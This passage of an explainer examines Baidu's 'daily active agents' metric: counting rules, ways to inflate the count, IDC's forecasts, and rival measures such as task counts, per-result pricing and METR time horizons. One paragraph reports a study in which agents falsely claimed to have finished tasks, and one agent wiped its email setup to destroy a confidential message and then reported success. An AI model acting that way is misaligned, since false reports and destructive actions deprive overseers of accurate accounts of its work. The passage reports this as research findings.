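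钛媒体 compares one strong agent with 100 sub-agents and points out that the company with the higher DAA isn't necessarily faster, more accurate or cheaper. Counting sub-agents as part of the agent that started them solves this case fairly well. This requires a record of which agent started which, but software that runs sub-agents already needs something similar to combine their results.

The hosted agent is harder to count. Yicai reports that at restaurant chains such as Haidilao, an agent can now handle calls about bookings and restaurant locations, work that used to occupy hundreds of staff. Counting it as one agent hides how much it does. Counting every caller is more informative, but it makes DAA nearly a count of daily users, the measure Li wanted to replace.

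If a DAA metric counts only agents that belong to a particular customer, it is hard to inflate but will often move with the number of users. It still adds information when people run several agents or leave them working overnight. If agents don't have to belong to anyone, the company can make the count differ from DAU as much as it likes.

An agent that finds no mail may be working or broken, as may a fraud detector that reports no fraud. The mail agent's owner could check by sending a test message each day and counting the agent as active only if it finds the message.

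For failed or redone work, OpenAI's approach is more useful than a simple yes or no. According to @IT, OpenAI sorts results into those that are usable as they are, those that need another attempt or a person's corrections, and those that a person has to take over. DuMate's wrongly sorted folder belongs in the last group and shouldn't count. If the manager had corrected two of the 60 expiry dates, most people would probably count the agent, but with 30 corrections many wouldn't. If DuMate fails twice and succeeds on the third attempt, it should count once, although the run rule would count it three times.

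When DuMate calls Miaoda and Famou, each of the three product teams could correctly report one active agent, but Baidu would be wrong to add them up and report three for one request. Meta has a similar problem with people who use both Facebook and Instagram, and it publishes an estimate of how many people use at least one of its apps. Baidu would need a comparable figure across its agents, especially since it promotes DuMate as a "unified gateway" to the others.

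A 24-hour broadcast by the Yijing presenter counts once if it starts at midnight, but once on each of two dates if it starts at noon. Who accepts a livestream is also unclear. The table is based on the assumption that the merchant accepts it by being satisfied with the broadcast. If acceptance required a sale, a presenter who talked for 24 hours and sold nothing would not count.

Miaoda counts as an active agent on the day it builds the app. The finished app isn't an agent, however many pupils use it, because it is ordinary software that follows fixed instructions. That would change if the child added an assistant that could find a free umbrella, message its owner and arrange a meeting place. Baidu would then have to decide whether to count one new agent or 500.

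### Raising the count without doing more work

A company with a million users could raise its DAA by switching on, by default, an agent that sends each of them a news summary every morning. Under the customer rule, DAA would rise by a million, even if nobody read the summaries. If each summary took 5,000 tokens at RMB 2 per million tokens, they would cost RMB 10,000 a day in total. Under the acceptance rule, the agent would add at most one to DAA, unless the company counted each user's summary as a separate agent and treated silence as acceptance.

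Timing can also raise the count. If an agent writes all seven of a customer's weekly reports on Monday, it adds an average of one seventh to DAA over the week. Writing one report a day instead raises that average to one, though the customer still gets seven reports.

The company could also split one office assistant into separate email, calendar and travel agents, give an agent a new identity after every task, or relabel existing software as agents. A nightly backup, for example, finishes a task every day and produces a result its owner wants, so it is left out of the count only because it doesn't meet the definition of an agent.

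Loose wording can inflate a count of daily active agents. In July, a blogger wrote in *Token 退烧，百度DAA交出AI价值标尺第一份答卷* (2026) that Microsoft's chief executive had spoken of 20 million agents running inside the company. In the next paragraph, the blogger called them 20 million *daily active* agents, but an agent that is running hasn't necessarily finished anything that day.

An increase of this kind can be unintentional. DuMate's sub-agents contain failures, and an engineer who added them for that reason could multiply a loosely defined DAA overnight. A company that changes how its agents are built should therefore recalculate its earlier figures under the same rule, so that readers don't mistake a new design for growth.

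### How Twitter counted its users

Counting users is difficult too. In early 2019, Twitter, now called X, began reporting "monetizable" daily active users, which it defined as people, organisations and other accounts that logged in and used Twitter on a given day through its website or apps that could show advertisements. Somebody who read tweets through an outside app without Twitter's advertisements didn't count. The definition suited a company that depended on advertising revenue, and Twitter warned that its figure wasn't comparable with those of other companies.

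Twitter miscounted its daily users even though it had published a definition. In March 2019 it began letting people link several accounts so that they could switch between them easily. When somebody used the main account, Twitter's system counted all the linked accounts as active. The company disclosed the error in April 2022 and corrected its earlier figures, which had been too high by up to 1.9 million users, or less than 1%.

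Counting every sub-agent as active when one agent does a job would be much like Twitter's mistake of counting one person's linked accounts separately. The overcount could be far larger, because a single request can easily start dozens of sub-agents, while few people link dozens of Twitter accounts. Twitter's count also had a correct answer, since one person was behind the linked accounts, but there is often no equivalent fact for agents, so the company has to choose a rule.

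User counts are also easier for outsiders to check. Research firms can estimate an app's audience by tracking how a sample of people use their phones, but they can't see how many agents run on Baidu's servers or which results customers accepted.

This makes the three conditions that 钛媒体 set in July fairly reasonable: Baidu should publish its own figures; the industry should agree on how to define an agent, remove duplicates, and measure success rates and unit costs; and outsiders should be able to audit the results. Baidu partly met the first condition in November when it published an internal figure, but that figure is hard to audit without a counting rule.

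### IDC's other factors

According to 山上, IDC's report divides DAA into six dimensions: the number of active agents, task execution, delivery of results, effective tokens, cooperation between people and agents, and governance and risk. The report also covers how much of the agents' work the business adopts. IDC advises companies to spend the first six months getting used to the measures and to wait 18 months before changing their organisation.

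Wu Lianfeng, IDC's chief analyst in China, gave Yicai a formula for value:

**active agents × tasks per agent × quality of completion ÷ token and operating costs**

The formula's first two factors, the number of agents and the number of tasks per agent, multiply to give the total number of tasks. The product is 100 whether one agent does 100 tasks or 100 agents do one task each. Splitting agents therefore can't raise the result, because the number of agents cancels out. A company that knows how many tasks its agents completed can use the formula without knowing its DAA.

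IDC's forecasts suggest that the number of agents will be a poor guide to the number of tasks. In a post on its website, IDC predicts that the number of tasks will grow much faster.

If "quality" means the share of tasks that somebody accepts, Wu's formula gives the number of accepted tasks per yuan. On 17 July, the day of IDC's pre-release, OpenAI proposed the inverse, total cost divided by the number of successful tasks. OpenAI's total includes staff time spent checking and redoing the work, according to @IT. Wu's "operating costs" may or may not include that time, which makes a large difference if people have to correct many results.

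Wu's formula, as Yicai reports it, has no term for what a task is worth. 钛媒体 does list value per task among the factors in the IDC and Baidu framework, along with tasks per agent, quality and running costs. Putting all of them together and subtracting the cost gives this reconstruction:

**net value = active agents × tasks per agent × share accepted × value per accepted task − total cost**

The subtraction matters because a ratio doesn't measure scale. An agent that produces RMB 100 of value at a cost of RMB 10 has a better ratio than one that produces RMB 1 million at a cost of RMB 200,000, but most companies would prefer the second.

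Here is an example with invented numbers. Firm A uses agents to sort customers' emails, and Firm B uses them to review contracts.

| Per day | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Active agents | 100 | 10 |
| Tasks per agent | 20 | 10 |
| Share accepted | 70% | 90% |
| Accepted tasks | 1,400 | 90 |
| Value per accepted task | RMB 5 | RMB 200 |
| Total value | RMB 7,000 | RMB 18,000 |
| Total cost | RMB 4,000 | RMB 6,000 |
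| Accepted tasks per RMB 1,000 of cost (Wu's formula) | 350 | 15 |
| **Net value** | **RMB 3,000** | **RMB 12,000** |

Firm A has ten times as many active agents, but Firm B produces four times as much net value. Wu's formula makes the comparison worse, because it puts Firm A ahead by a factor of 23. The formula works well for comparing two agents that do the same job, or one agent before and after an upgrade, but not for comparing emails with contracts.

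The reconstruction's weakness is that someone has to estimate what an accepted task is worth. For a contract review, a company could use what a law firm would have charged, but it might never have paid for that review. Managers who have just bought an expensive agent also have a reason to guess high. Where the result appears directly in the accounts, that figure is better than an estimate.

Yicai reports two cases where it does, although both sets of figures come from companies that sell the agents. In the first, an agent decides how much fresh food an overseas supermarket chain should reorder. The chain sells RMB 3 billion to 4 billion of fresh food a year and used to lose 8% to 9% of it. The agent reportedly cut the loss by one percentage point, worth about RMB 30 million to 40 million a year. In the second, 容联云's customer-service agent costs RMB 2,000 to 3,000 a month, compared with RMB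 5,000 to 8,000 for an employee.

If each customer-service agent replaces one employee, it saves about RMB 48,000 a year, using the midpoints of both ranges. Before subtracting what the supermarket's agent costs, a company would need between 600 and 850 customer-service agents to match it, though the supermarket would have only one daily active agent.

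## The counts and forecasts published so far

The DAA figures Baidu has published so far cover only agents working inside the company. At the Baidu World conference on 12 November 2026, Li said their average daily number had risen from about 5,000 to 37,000 in a year, according to 第一财经's *李彦宏：百度内部DAA一年内增至3.7万，涨了6倍多* (2026). The number of effective tasks they completed rose from an average of 84,000 a week to more than 1 million.

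### Baidu's internal count

| Inside Baidu | A year earlier | November 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average daily active agents | About 5,000 | 37,000 | 7.4 times |
| Effective tasks per week | 84,000 | More than 1 million | About 12 times |
| Effective tasks per active agent per day | 2.4 | 3.9 | 1.6 times |

The last row shows weekly tasks divided by seven and then by the number of agents. If both counts cover only a five-day working week, the results are 3.4 and 5.4, but the growth is the same.

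Most of the growth came from having more agents. If each agent had kept to 2.4 tasks a day, 37,000 agents would have completed about 620,000 tasks a week. The other 380,000 came from agents completing more tasks each, which DAA doesn't measure, so Baidu was right to publish both the agent and task counts.

Baidu hasn't published its criteria for an effective task, so it's unclear whether the agents did more useful work. An employee who used to ask for a whole report could now ask for the outline, the text and the charts separately, and that might count as three effective tasks instead of one.

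The starting figure is also uncertain. Li proposed DAA only in May 2026, so Baidu probably calculated the 5,000 afterwards from older records, which may have lacked some of the data the current rule requires. Baidu's agents also changed during the year, for example when DuMate absorbed functions from other tools. Depending on the rule, that merger could have changed the count without changing anyone's work.

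Baidu didn't say how many tasks failed. A million completed tasks a week would be impressive if 50,000 others failed, but much less so if 3 million did. Baidu also gave no cost figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the average task became cheaper.

The most important omission is the time the agents save. If each task saves an employee one minute, a million tasks a week save about 17,000 hours, the working time of roughly 420 people. If each saves half an hour, they save 500,000 hours, the working time of 12,500 people. Baidu would also have to subtract the time its staff spend checking the results.

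Li also mentioned 4,300 "workspaces" and more than 20,000 skills that teams have collected so that colleagues and agents can reuse what one person has learned. This reuse could explain why each agent now completes more tasks, but the skills total includes skills whether or not anyone still uses them.

A count of customers' agents would be more informative, partly because Baidu's employees have some reason to raise a number that their chief executive announces on stage. It would probably also be much larger. DuMate had 6.74 million monthly desktop users in July, and finishing a task for just one in 180 of them on a given day would make 37,000 active agents. Baidu had published no such count by early December, and no outside auditor appears to have checked the internal one.

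### A forecast older than the metric

The available worldwide figures are estimates and forecasts from IDC, which worked with Baidu on the July report about DAA. 钛媒体 and 郑 both reported that IDC estimated 28.6 million active agents in 2025 and forecast 79.4 million in 2026 and 2.216 billion in 2030. The number would nearly triple in 2026 and then grow by about 130% a year through 2030.

IDC made this forecast before Li proposed DAA. IDC's *Agent Adoption* (2025), published on 10 December, presented the first results of a new forecasting model and predicted more than 1 billion "actively deployed" agents by 2029, about 40 times as many as in 2025. Early in 2026, a Chinese post by IDC gave the figures of 28.6 million and 2.216 billion "active agents" (活跃Agent). The July report on DAA repeated both numbers.

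That is good evidence that the numbers don't measure DAA as Li defined it. Counting only agents that deliver results on a given day should have lowered the totals, unless the original model already excluded idle and failed agents. Nothing in IDC's earlier posts suggests that it did.

It is unclear whether IDC's figure is a daily count. The description of one slide in the December post refers to active agents "per day", but the text of the post refers to deployed agents, as does Dou in *China Enterprise AI Agent Adoption to Surge 135% a Year, IDC Reports*. A count of deployed agents can include agents that go unused for months.

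IDC's model also covers only agents that companies use. It divides them into four types:

- agents built into existing business software
- agents that employees put together with little or no code
- stand-alone agents that work across several systems
- agents that developers build for one customer or industry

IDC expects the second type to be the most numerous by 2030. None of the four types includes agents that people use privately, so IDC's forecast is narrower than Li's metric in that respect, though it is probably broader in its treatment of idle agents. These differences have opposite effects on the count, so there is no simple way to convert one count into the other.

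### From four tasks a day to 513

IDC's Chinese post forecasts tasks and tokens as well as the number of agents. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the first three.

| Worldwide | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Active agents | 28.6 million | 2.216 billion |
| Tasks per year | 44 billion | 415 trillion |
| Tokens per year | 0.0005 quadrillion | 152,667 quadrillion |
| Tasks per agent per day | 4 | 513 |
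| Tokens per task | 11 | 368,000 |

An agent that completes 513 tasks a day averages one every 2.8 minutes, day and night. Software can easily work at that pace if the tasks are small, such as checking an inbox, but the pace is much harder to believe for work like the report on 60 contracts.

"Tasks" may be a loose translation. The December post predicts 217 billion *actions* a day in 2029, or about 79 trillion a year. The Chinese series would reach about 67 trillion tasks that year at its average rate of growth. These totals are close enough that they probably count the same thing. Neither post defines an action, but the word suggests something smaller than a finished job.

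This matters for DAA because the agents IDC counts as active may not all deliver something each day. In 2025, IDC's 28.6 million agents performed about 120 million actions a day in total. If a finished job took ten actions on average, they could have finished at most 12 million jobs a day, so at least 16 million of them would have delivered nothing on a typical day. If a job took only one or two actions, all of them could have delivered something.

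IDC's figure of four tasks per agent in 2025 doesn't confirm Baidu's similar-looking 2.4, because an effective task at Baidu may contain dozens of actions.

### Eleven tokens per task

The 2025 figure of eleven tokens can't be right. The request "sort these contracts by expiry date" would use most of them, leaving too few to read the contracts.

A comparison with total token use gives the same result. CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) reports that China alone used 21.1 quadrillion tokens in 2025. IDC's figure for the agents of all the world's companies is 500 billion tokens, an amount China used every 12 minutes or so on average.

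The most likely explanation is a confusion between tokens and calls. IDC's December post gives the daily total for 2029 as 3.7 "TeraTokens/Calls", a unit that Perilli's slides, *Preparing for the Agent Economy* (2026), define as a trillion "tokens/calls". A call is a single request to a model or another program, and it can use thousands of tokens. The 2029 total comes to 17 tokens or calls per action, close to the 11 for 2025. A small task could reasonably take 11 calls but would need more than 11 tokens.

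The price supports this explanation. IDC expects delivering the 2029 total to cost more than $68 billion a year, or about $50 per million units, which is far too expensive for tokens. IT-Online's *China is leading the AI Supercycle* (2026) reports IDC's 2026 forecast for China's market in rented AI models as 40 quadrillion "token calls" and RMB 18.6 billion of revenue, or less than RMB 0.5 per million. The unit there must be the token, despite the name, so IDC seems to use similar labels for very different quantities.

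The 2030 figure has the opposite problem, because its tasks are large, at 368,000 tokens each, but each agent still does 513 of them a day, which takes about 189 million tokens. If companies paid the Chinese price above and it fell by 30% a year until 2030, the tokens would still cost about $2.4 trillion a year, more than the $2.1 trillion IDC forecasts for *all* enterprise spending on AI in 2029. Prices could fall faster, but it seems more likely that the number of tasks and the number of tokens per task shouldn't be multiplied together.

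IDC does not appear to have published a correction. The Chinese post gives a growth rate of 3,418% a year, but its own figures imply about 4,880%. In September, IDC and the server maker Inspur published *2026年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告* (a report on China's AI computing power), which gives a rate of 4,822.6% a year for 2026 to 2030. It explains that a single task used to take tens of tokens and now takes tens or even hundreds of thousands. The report therefore treats the low starting figure as an accurate description of early agents.

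If the 2030 total is unchanged, the new growth rate implies that company agents worldwide will use about 26 trillion tokens in all of 2026. China's daily token use passed 500 trillion in June, according to TechNode. At that rate, China uses 26 trillion tokens in about 75 minutes.

The September report's forecasts for China are also hard to reconcile. It forecasts that token use will grow by 3,499.3% a year, or about 1.7 million-fold between 2026 and 2030, while China's AI computing power grows only fourfold. Better chips and software will produce more tokens from the same computing power, but nowhere near 400,000 times as many. Both forecasts could be right only if agents used almost no computing power in 2026, yet the report describes them as already driving demand for it.

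CnTechPost's *IDC expects China's token consumption to surge 20-fold in 2026* (2026) reports a separate IDC forecast that China's total would reach 40 quadrillion tokens in 2026. A 20-fold rise means the 2025 total was 2 quadrillion, less than a tenth of the 21.1 quadrillion reported for that year. At the June 2026 rate, China would use 40 quadrillion tokens in 80 days. IT-Online applies the 40 quadrillion figure only to the market for rented models, which excludes tokens companies use in their own products. That narrower scope probably explains much of the gap.

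IDC presents its figures for agents, tasks and tokens as results of one model, and at least one of the three is wrong by a very large factor. The agent counts could still be right, because a model can estimate agents well and tokens badly. But it makes sense to treat the 2.216 billion as a rough guess that the number of agents will grow very quickly, and not to rely on all four digits.

### How many of the agents are in China?

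IDC and Inspur's report forecasts 4.95 million active agents in China in 2026 and 197 million in 2030, according to WAM (2026), the news agency of the United Arab Emirates. WAM writes that China has "already reached" the 2026 figure, but that figure is a forecast for a year that still had more than three months left.

In March, Dou reported a much larger forecast of more than 350 million active agents in Chinese companies by 2031. At the 135% annual growth Dou reports, that implies about 4.9 million in 2026, almost the same starting point as the other forecast. Both figures therefore seem to come from the same series, and most of the difference is the extra year. Growth from 197 million to 350 million in 2031 would be 78%, about half the earlier rate, which is plausible as the market matures. IDC may also have revised its forecast between March and September.

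Some reports leave out these details, which makes the figures look less compatible. CnTechPost's April article on token use repeats the 350 million figure but omits the year and the fact that it covers only companies. A reader could easily take it for a forecast of all agents in China in the near future.

More than half of these agents would be fairly simple to make. Dou reports that IDC expects the number built on low-code and no-code platforms in China to grow from 3 million in 2026 to 200 million in 2031. An employee can build such an agent by dragging parts around a screen, and may stop using it after a couple of tries. The number of the 200 million that deliver anything on a given day will depend largely on how many people keep using the agents they built.

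By IDC's figures, China has about 6% of the world's active agents in 2026 and 9% in 2030, a surprisingly small share for a country that uses so many tokens. Part of the reason may be that IDC counts only companies' agents. DuMate alone had 6.74 million monthly users in July, more than all the agents IDC counts in China, and many of those people presumably use it privately. Not all of them use it every day, but a count that included personal agents could still be several times as high as IDC's.

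China scores higher on what IDC calls deployment penetration, at 81.0% against 78.1% for the leading level worldwide. But IDC reported in a December post that only 27% of Chinese companies had put agents into production, compared with 40% of American ones. Adoption could hardly have tripled in less than a year, so the two Chinese figures probably measure different things. The 81.0% figure may include companies that are only running trials.

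The same September report gives a figure for a much stricter measure, the share of agents that have really entered the core business and improve through feedback on their own results. In manufacturing, healthcare and energy, that share is 0%, which is presumably rounded, since Baidu says Famou does something like this at Qingdao port. Companies in these industries may have plenty of deployed agents, but almost none would count if DAA set the same requirements. Coding and office work are further ahead, according to the report, because the tasks have clear limits and people can check the results.

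### More than 10 billion

Li's forecast is larger than any of IDC's. In May, he predicted that the world's DAA might eventually exceed 10 billion, as Huanqiu and HK01's *百度李彥宏：AI產業進入應用階段 DAA為新型度量指標* (2026) reported. Neither report says when DAA might reach that total, and Li doesn't seem to have set a date.

The world has about 8.3 billion people, so 10 billion active agents would mean 1.2 per person. If one person in four used agents, each user would need nearly five that deliver results every day to reach that total. IDC's forecast of 2.216 billion agents for 2030 is about one for every four people.

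Li's figure of 10 billion is about 4.5 times IDC's forecast for 2030. The number of agents would pass 10 billion in 2032 if it kept growing by 130% a year, or in 2033 if growth slowed to 78%, as IDC's Chinese figures suggest for 2031. Li's figure is therefore not far-fetched if IDC's forecast is right, although IDC counts only companies' agents and may include idle ones.

How hard it would be to reach the predicted 10 billion agents depends mostly on the counting rule. If each agent completed 3.9 tasks a day, like those inside Baidu, and a person spent one minute checking each result, checking would take 650 million hours a day, a full working day for about 81 million people. A strict count could reach 10 billion only if software did most of the checking or people accepted most results without looking at them.

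With a loose count, ten apps with a billion users each could get there overnight by switching on a daily news summary for everyone.

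## What other companies measure

A worldwide count of daily active agents would require other companies to count theirs, and there is little sign that they do. In July, 钛媒体 looked at what four of Baidu's Chinese rivals publish and did not find DAA among their core measures. Alibaba stressed revenue from its cloud and AI products. ByteDance and Tencent gave figures for tokens and product use, and the model company MiniMax reported its revenue, subscriptions and share of business outside China.

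Later figures from Chinese companies follow the same pattern. In September, the short-video company Kuaishou counted the people using its data agent, which finds and analyses company data for employees. The agent had more than 10,600 weekly users who held 55 conversations each, 王 reports in *快手Data Agent周活破万，大厂竞赛进入“兑现期”* (2026). The model developer DeepSeek said in November that its agent platform had 1.54 million daily users and processed 92 trillion tokens a day, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek Harness reports over 1.5 million daily active users*.

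DeepSeek's figures are a decent argument for a metric like DAA. They come to about 60 million tokens per user per day, far more than anyone could read or write, so many users probably keep agents running for hours. The user count doesn't measure how many agents they run or whether those agents finish any tasks.

### What Baidu tells its investors

Baidu itself has not made DAA part of its regular reporting to investors. Li presented the first-quarter results on 18 May, five days after he proposed the metric, but did not mention it in his prepared remarks, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Baidu Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026). He did say that customers' daily token use had grown to nearly seven times its level a year earlier. Nobody, including the analysts, brought up DAA on the second-quarter call on 18 August (Baidu, 2026).

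| Results | Users | Tokens | DAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter, 18 May | Daily users of ERNIE Assistant, Baidu's chatbot, nearly doubled in a year | Customers' daily use nearly 7 times as high | Not in the prepared remarks |
| Second quarter, 18 August | Miaoda's monthly users up 67% since March; ERNIE Assistant's daily users up 83% in a year | Revenue from customers' use up more than ninefold | Not in the release's highlights or on the call |
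| Third quarter, 16 November | "AI DAU penetration" in two apps up 60.7% in a year | Revenue from customers' use up 1,159% | Not in the release's highlights |

Li had announced an internal DAA figure on stage four days before Baidu published the third-quarter release in the last row. The release covers the same conference and some of its new products, but its operational highlights omit the agent count. Baidu instead gave the growth of "AI DAU penetration", presumably the share of daily users who try an app's AI features, without giving its level. So Baidu was still measuring its AI partly by daily users.

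There are reasonable excuses for this. Investors compare figures from quarter to quarter, so a company should settle its definition before it publishes a new figure, and three or six months may be too short for that. The need for an audit is a weaker excuse, since Baidu already gives investors unaudited operational data from its internal records. Li also expected DAA to be tested in practice over the following 12 months, until about mid-2027, according to 钛媒体.

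### IDC's part in it

The main outside support for DAA comes from IDC. According to 山上, IDC's July report calls DAA a new measure of what AI is worth to companies. IDC sells research and advice, often to the technology companies it writes about. For example, the analyst quoted in its January forecast of active agents also consults for clients on the products and markets for language models and agents. IDC also ranks suppliers, and in its latest assessment of data agents in China, it shortlisted 18 companies, named four as leaders and put Alibaba Cloud first.

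钛媒体 rightly concludes that IDC's involvement isn't the same as recognition by the industry, but that doesn't make IDC's figures wrong. IDC's forecast is older than DAA, so IDC can't have invented the numbers to support the metric. The cooperation added the name, and with it the impression that an independent body had been counting DAA.

In January, IDC advised suppliers to charge by execution, result or value instead of per employee, because one agent could do in a day what used to take several people. It expects purely per-employee pricing to disappear by the end of 2028.

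### Does each company pick the measure that flatters it?

A 钛媒体 column makes the broader charge that companies choose whichever measure shows off their strengths. Huawei's individual chips lag behind the most advanced ones, so it links 1,024 of them and asks customers to compare whole systems. Robot makers count the machines they have produced, which shows that they can build robots but not that anyone has put them to work. The column treats DAA as Baidu's attempt to define how the industry measures progress.

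A measure can suit the company that proposes it and still be a good one. Daily active users suited companies that made their money from advertising, and investors still found the figure useful. DAA also doesn't obviously make the company look good. Baidu's 37,000 internal agents come to about 1.4 for each of the roughly 27,000 people its General Business employed in June, which is a modest number. If Li had only wanted an impressive growth rate, he could have cited Baidu's revenue from customers' tokens, which grew more than twelvefold in a year.

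This reply addresses Li's motives but not the lack of adoption. 钛媒体 argues that DAA becomes a standard only when competitors, investors and auditors use it, and Baidu can't make that happen by announcing the metric. Baidu could start by reporting DAA to investors every quarter under a fixed rule, even when the number falls.

### Counting finished tasks

The closest rival to DAA is a count of the tasks agents complete. Salesforce, the American maker of sales and customer service software, introduced one in February 2026 called Agentic Work Units. Each unit is one discrete task, such as updating a customer's record. Salesforce said its agents had completed 2.4 billion units, using nearly 20 trillion tokens.

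Unlike DAA, a task count rises when an agent does more work, and it doesn't have to change when a company splits the agent into five. Its weakness is that someone has to decide how big a task is. Salesforce's totals come to about 8,000 tokens per unit of work. At that rate, an agent that used 200,000 tokens to report on 60 contracts would have done 25 units, even if a manager had asked for one report. A supplier can raise the count by recording smaller steps, much as it can raise DAA by creating smaller agents.

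This also makes task counts hard to compare. Kuaishou's figures imply about 580,000 conversations with its data agent each week, while Baidu reports more than a million effective internal tasks a week. A conversation at Kuaishou might contain several of Baidu's tasks, or none if the employee gave up before completing one.

Kuaishou also reports a more useful figure, a median efficiency gain of 13 times per task, but it applies only to the tasks people give the agent. If an employee used to spend two hours a week looking up data and now spends nine minutes, the saving is 111 minutes, or 4.6% of a 40-hour week. That is a real benefit, but much smaller than a 13-fold gain in overall productivity. It is also unclear whether the figure accounts for the time people spend checking the answers.

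### Revenue and payment per result

Revenue is harder to inflate than either count because a customer has to pay, and it can reveal weaknesses that a count of agents would miss. According to MarketBeat's transcript, Miaoda's monthly users in March were up by about 70% in a quarter, and the proportion of its Chinese users who pay had roughly tripled since the end of 2025. If both figures cover the same people, Miaoda had about five times as many paying users as three months before. Yet revenue from AI Applications, which includes Miaoda, was about the same as a year earlier. Either the new customers pay very little or older products lost as much revenue as Miaoda gained.

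Revenue measures what customers pay, and a subscription brings in the same amount whether the agent works all month or not at all. Charging for each result would tie revenue to the work agents complete. According to MarketBeat's computer-generated summary of the May call, Baidu's management expects pricing for agents to move beyond tokens towards results.

Some customer-service software is already priced by results. Intercom charged 99 cents each time its agent, Fin, resolved a customer's problem, and nothing when it didn't. Its competitor Salesforce launched its agents in 2024 at $2 per conversation, whatever the outcome, and later offered a price of 10 cents per action.

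When a company counts resolved conversations, the difficulty is in defining "resolved". Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Many customers who leave are satisfied, but some have given up and will phone the next day, and Intercom charges 99 cents for those conversations too. A buyer can reduce this problem by insisting that a conversation counts as resolved only if the customer doesn't come back with the same question within, say, a week.

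Buyers can also pay for results without profiting from them. A promotional feature on Caixin's website cites a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, in which 80% said that AI had made their own work more efficient but only 37% said it had contributed to their company's operating profit. These are opinions, and some respondents may not know their company's finances well. Still, the gap is large, and it is consistent with people finishing their own part sooner and then waiting for a colleague's approval. About a fifth of respondents said that running costs, especially for tokens, limited how much their companies used AI.

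The same feature suggests that a company reorganised around agents should judge the effect by delivery time, the share of work that passes compliance checks, and whether results can be reproduced. It also mentions DAA, but as a sign of how widely Baidu uses agents, and this separation of use from effect seems about right.

### The length of task an agent can finish

A count of agents gives the same weight to one that drafts an email and one that rebuilds a database. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures the difference with a "time horizon", the length of task that an agent completes in 50% of attempts. Task length is how long the work takes a skilled person.

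METR gives an agent many tasks, mostly in software, for which it has estimated how long people need. It then fits a curve to the successes and failures. One way to write the curve is:

**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)**

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the agent's time horizon and β describes how quickly the agent's chances fall as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the agent has a 50% chance of success. An agent with a horizon of ten hours and a β of 1 would succeed at 91% of one-hour tasks but 20% of forty-hour tasks.

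Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for the best model of early 2025 and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, METR's first estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. The interval was wide because METR had too few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Anthropic has since released considerably stronger models, which makes this problem worse.

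The horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, though people sometimes misread it as the time an agent can run on its own. An agent may need only half an hour for a task that takes a person ten hours, and one that runs all night may be stuck. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for office work. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon at 80% reliability was only about a fifth as long.

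The time horizon captures the size and difficulty of work, which DAA leaves out. It would be a poor replacement for DAA, though, because it measures what a model can do in tests, not what people use it for. For example, a company could use an agent with a very long time horizon just to sort invoices.

### When finished work isn't good enough

All these measures are less reliable if agents finish work that nobody can use. The research group Epoch AI tested for this in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees.

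None of the six models met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They did better on other tasks, and two of the Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

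If each model had delivered its work through an agent on the same day, Li's May wording would probably give a DAA of six, while a rule that required Epoch's approval would give zero. Neither number describes the work well. A report that scores 82% against a demanding standard may be a very useful draft, especially if an expert can correct it in an hour, and most office work is easier than Epoch's research. But a count of agents would miss the 17-point gap between the two leading models, which would matter a great deal to whoever had to make the corrections.

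Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a problem for any plan to let software decide which results count, and a worldwide DAA in the billions would depend on software for most of its checking.

Automatic tests have a similar problem. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of real software projects reviewed changes that AI agents had written and that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them. The share would probably be lower today, since the agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to criticism as a human programmer would.

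Agents can also be wrong about whether they have finished a task. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Natalie Shapira and colleagues gave several agents their own email accounts, files and memory, and twenty researchers spent two weeks working with them and trying to make them fail. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. One wiped its local email setup to destroy a confidential message and reported success, but the message was still on the mail provider's server. These are case studies, many under deliberate pressure, so they don't show how often this happens in an ordinary office, but they do show why a company shouldn't rely on an agent's own report of its results, as the loosest versions of DAA would.

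### Cost per accepted result

The cost, including staff time, of each result that a person accepts is the measure that best deals with these problems, and OpenAI proposed a similar one in July. Hardly any company publishes this figure, so the nearest evidence is the prices suppliers charge, which can be well below the true cost.

Suppose a shop pays 99 cents for each of 100 conversations that its agent has supposedly resolved, or $99 in total. Twenty of those customers had actually given up, and they phone the next day. If each call costs the shop $5 in staff time, it spends $199 on 80 real resolutions, or $2.49 each. That is two and a half times the advertised price, but it may still be cheaper than answering all 100 customers by phone.

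Cost per accepted result also rises when extra agents or unread news summaries inflate DAA, because they add to the cost but not to the accepted results.

This measure also has faults. The figure depends on how strict the person accepting the work is, so a tired employee who approves everything will make the agent look excellent. Like Wu's formula, it doesn't account for the value of a result. A company can also improve the figure by giving the agent only the easiest jobs.

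It also doesn't show what would have happened without the agent, which requires a comparison. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson et al., 2025) used data on 5,172 customer-service employees to compare work with and without an AI assistant. Employees resolved 15% more problems per hour on average with the assistant, and less experienced employees resolved about 30% more. The assistant only suggested what to say and a person finished every task, so it would add nothing to DAA under the stricter definitions.

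### One firm under four measures

A hypothetical firm answers 10,000 enquiries a day for 40 online shops. If its staff answered them all, each enquiry would cost RMB 6, for a total of RMB 60,000 a day.

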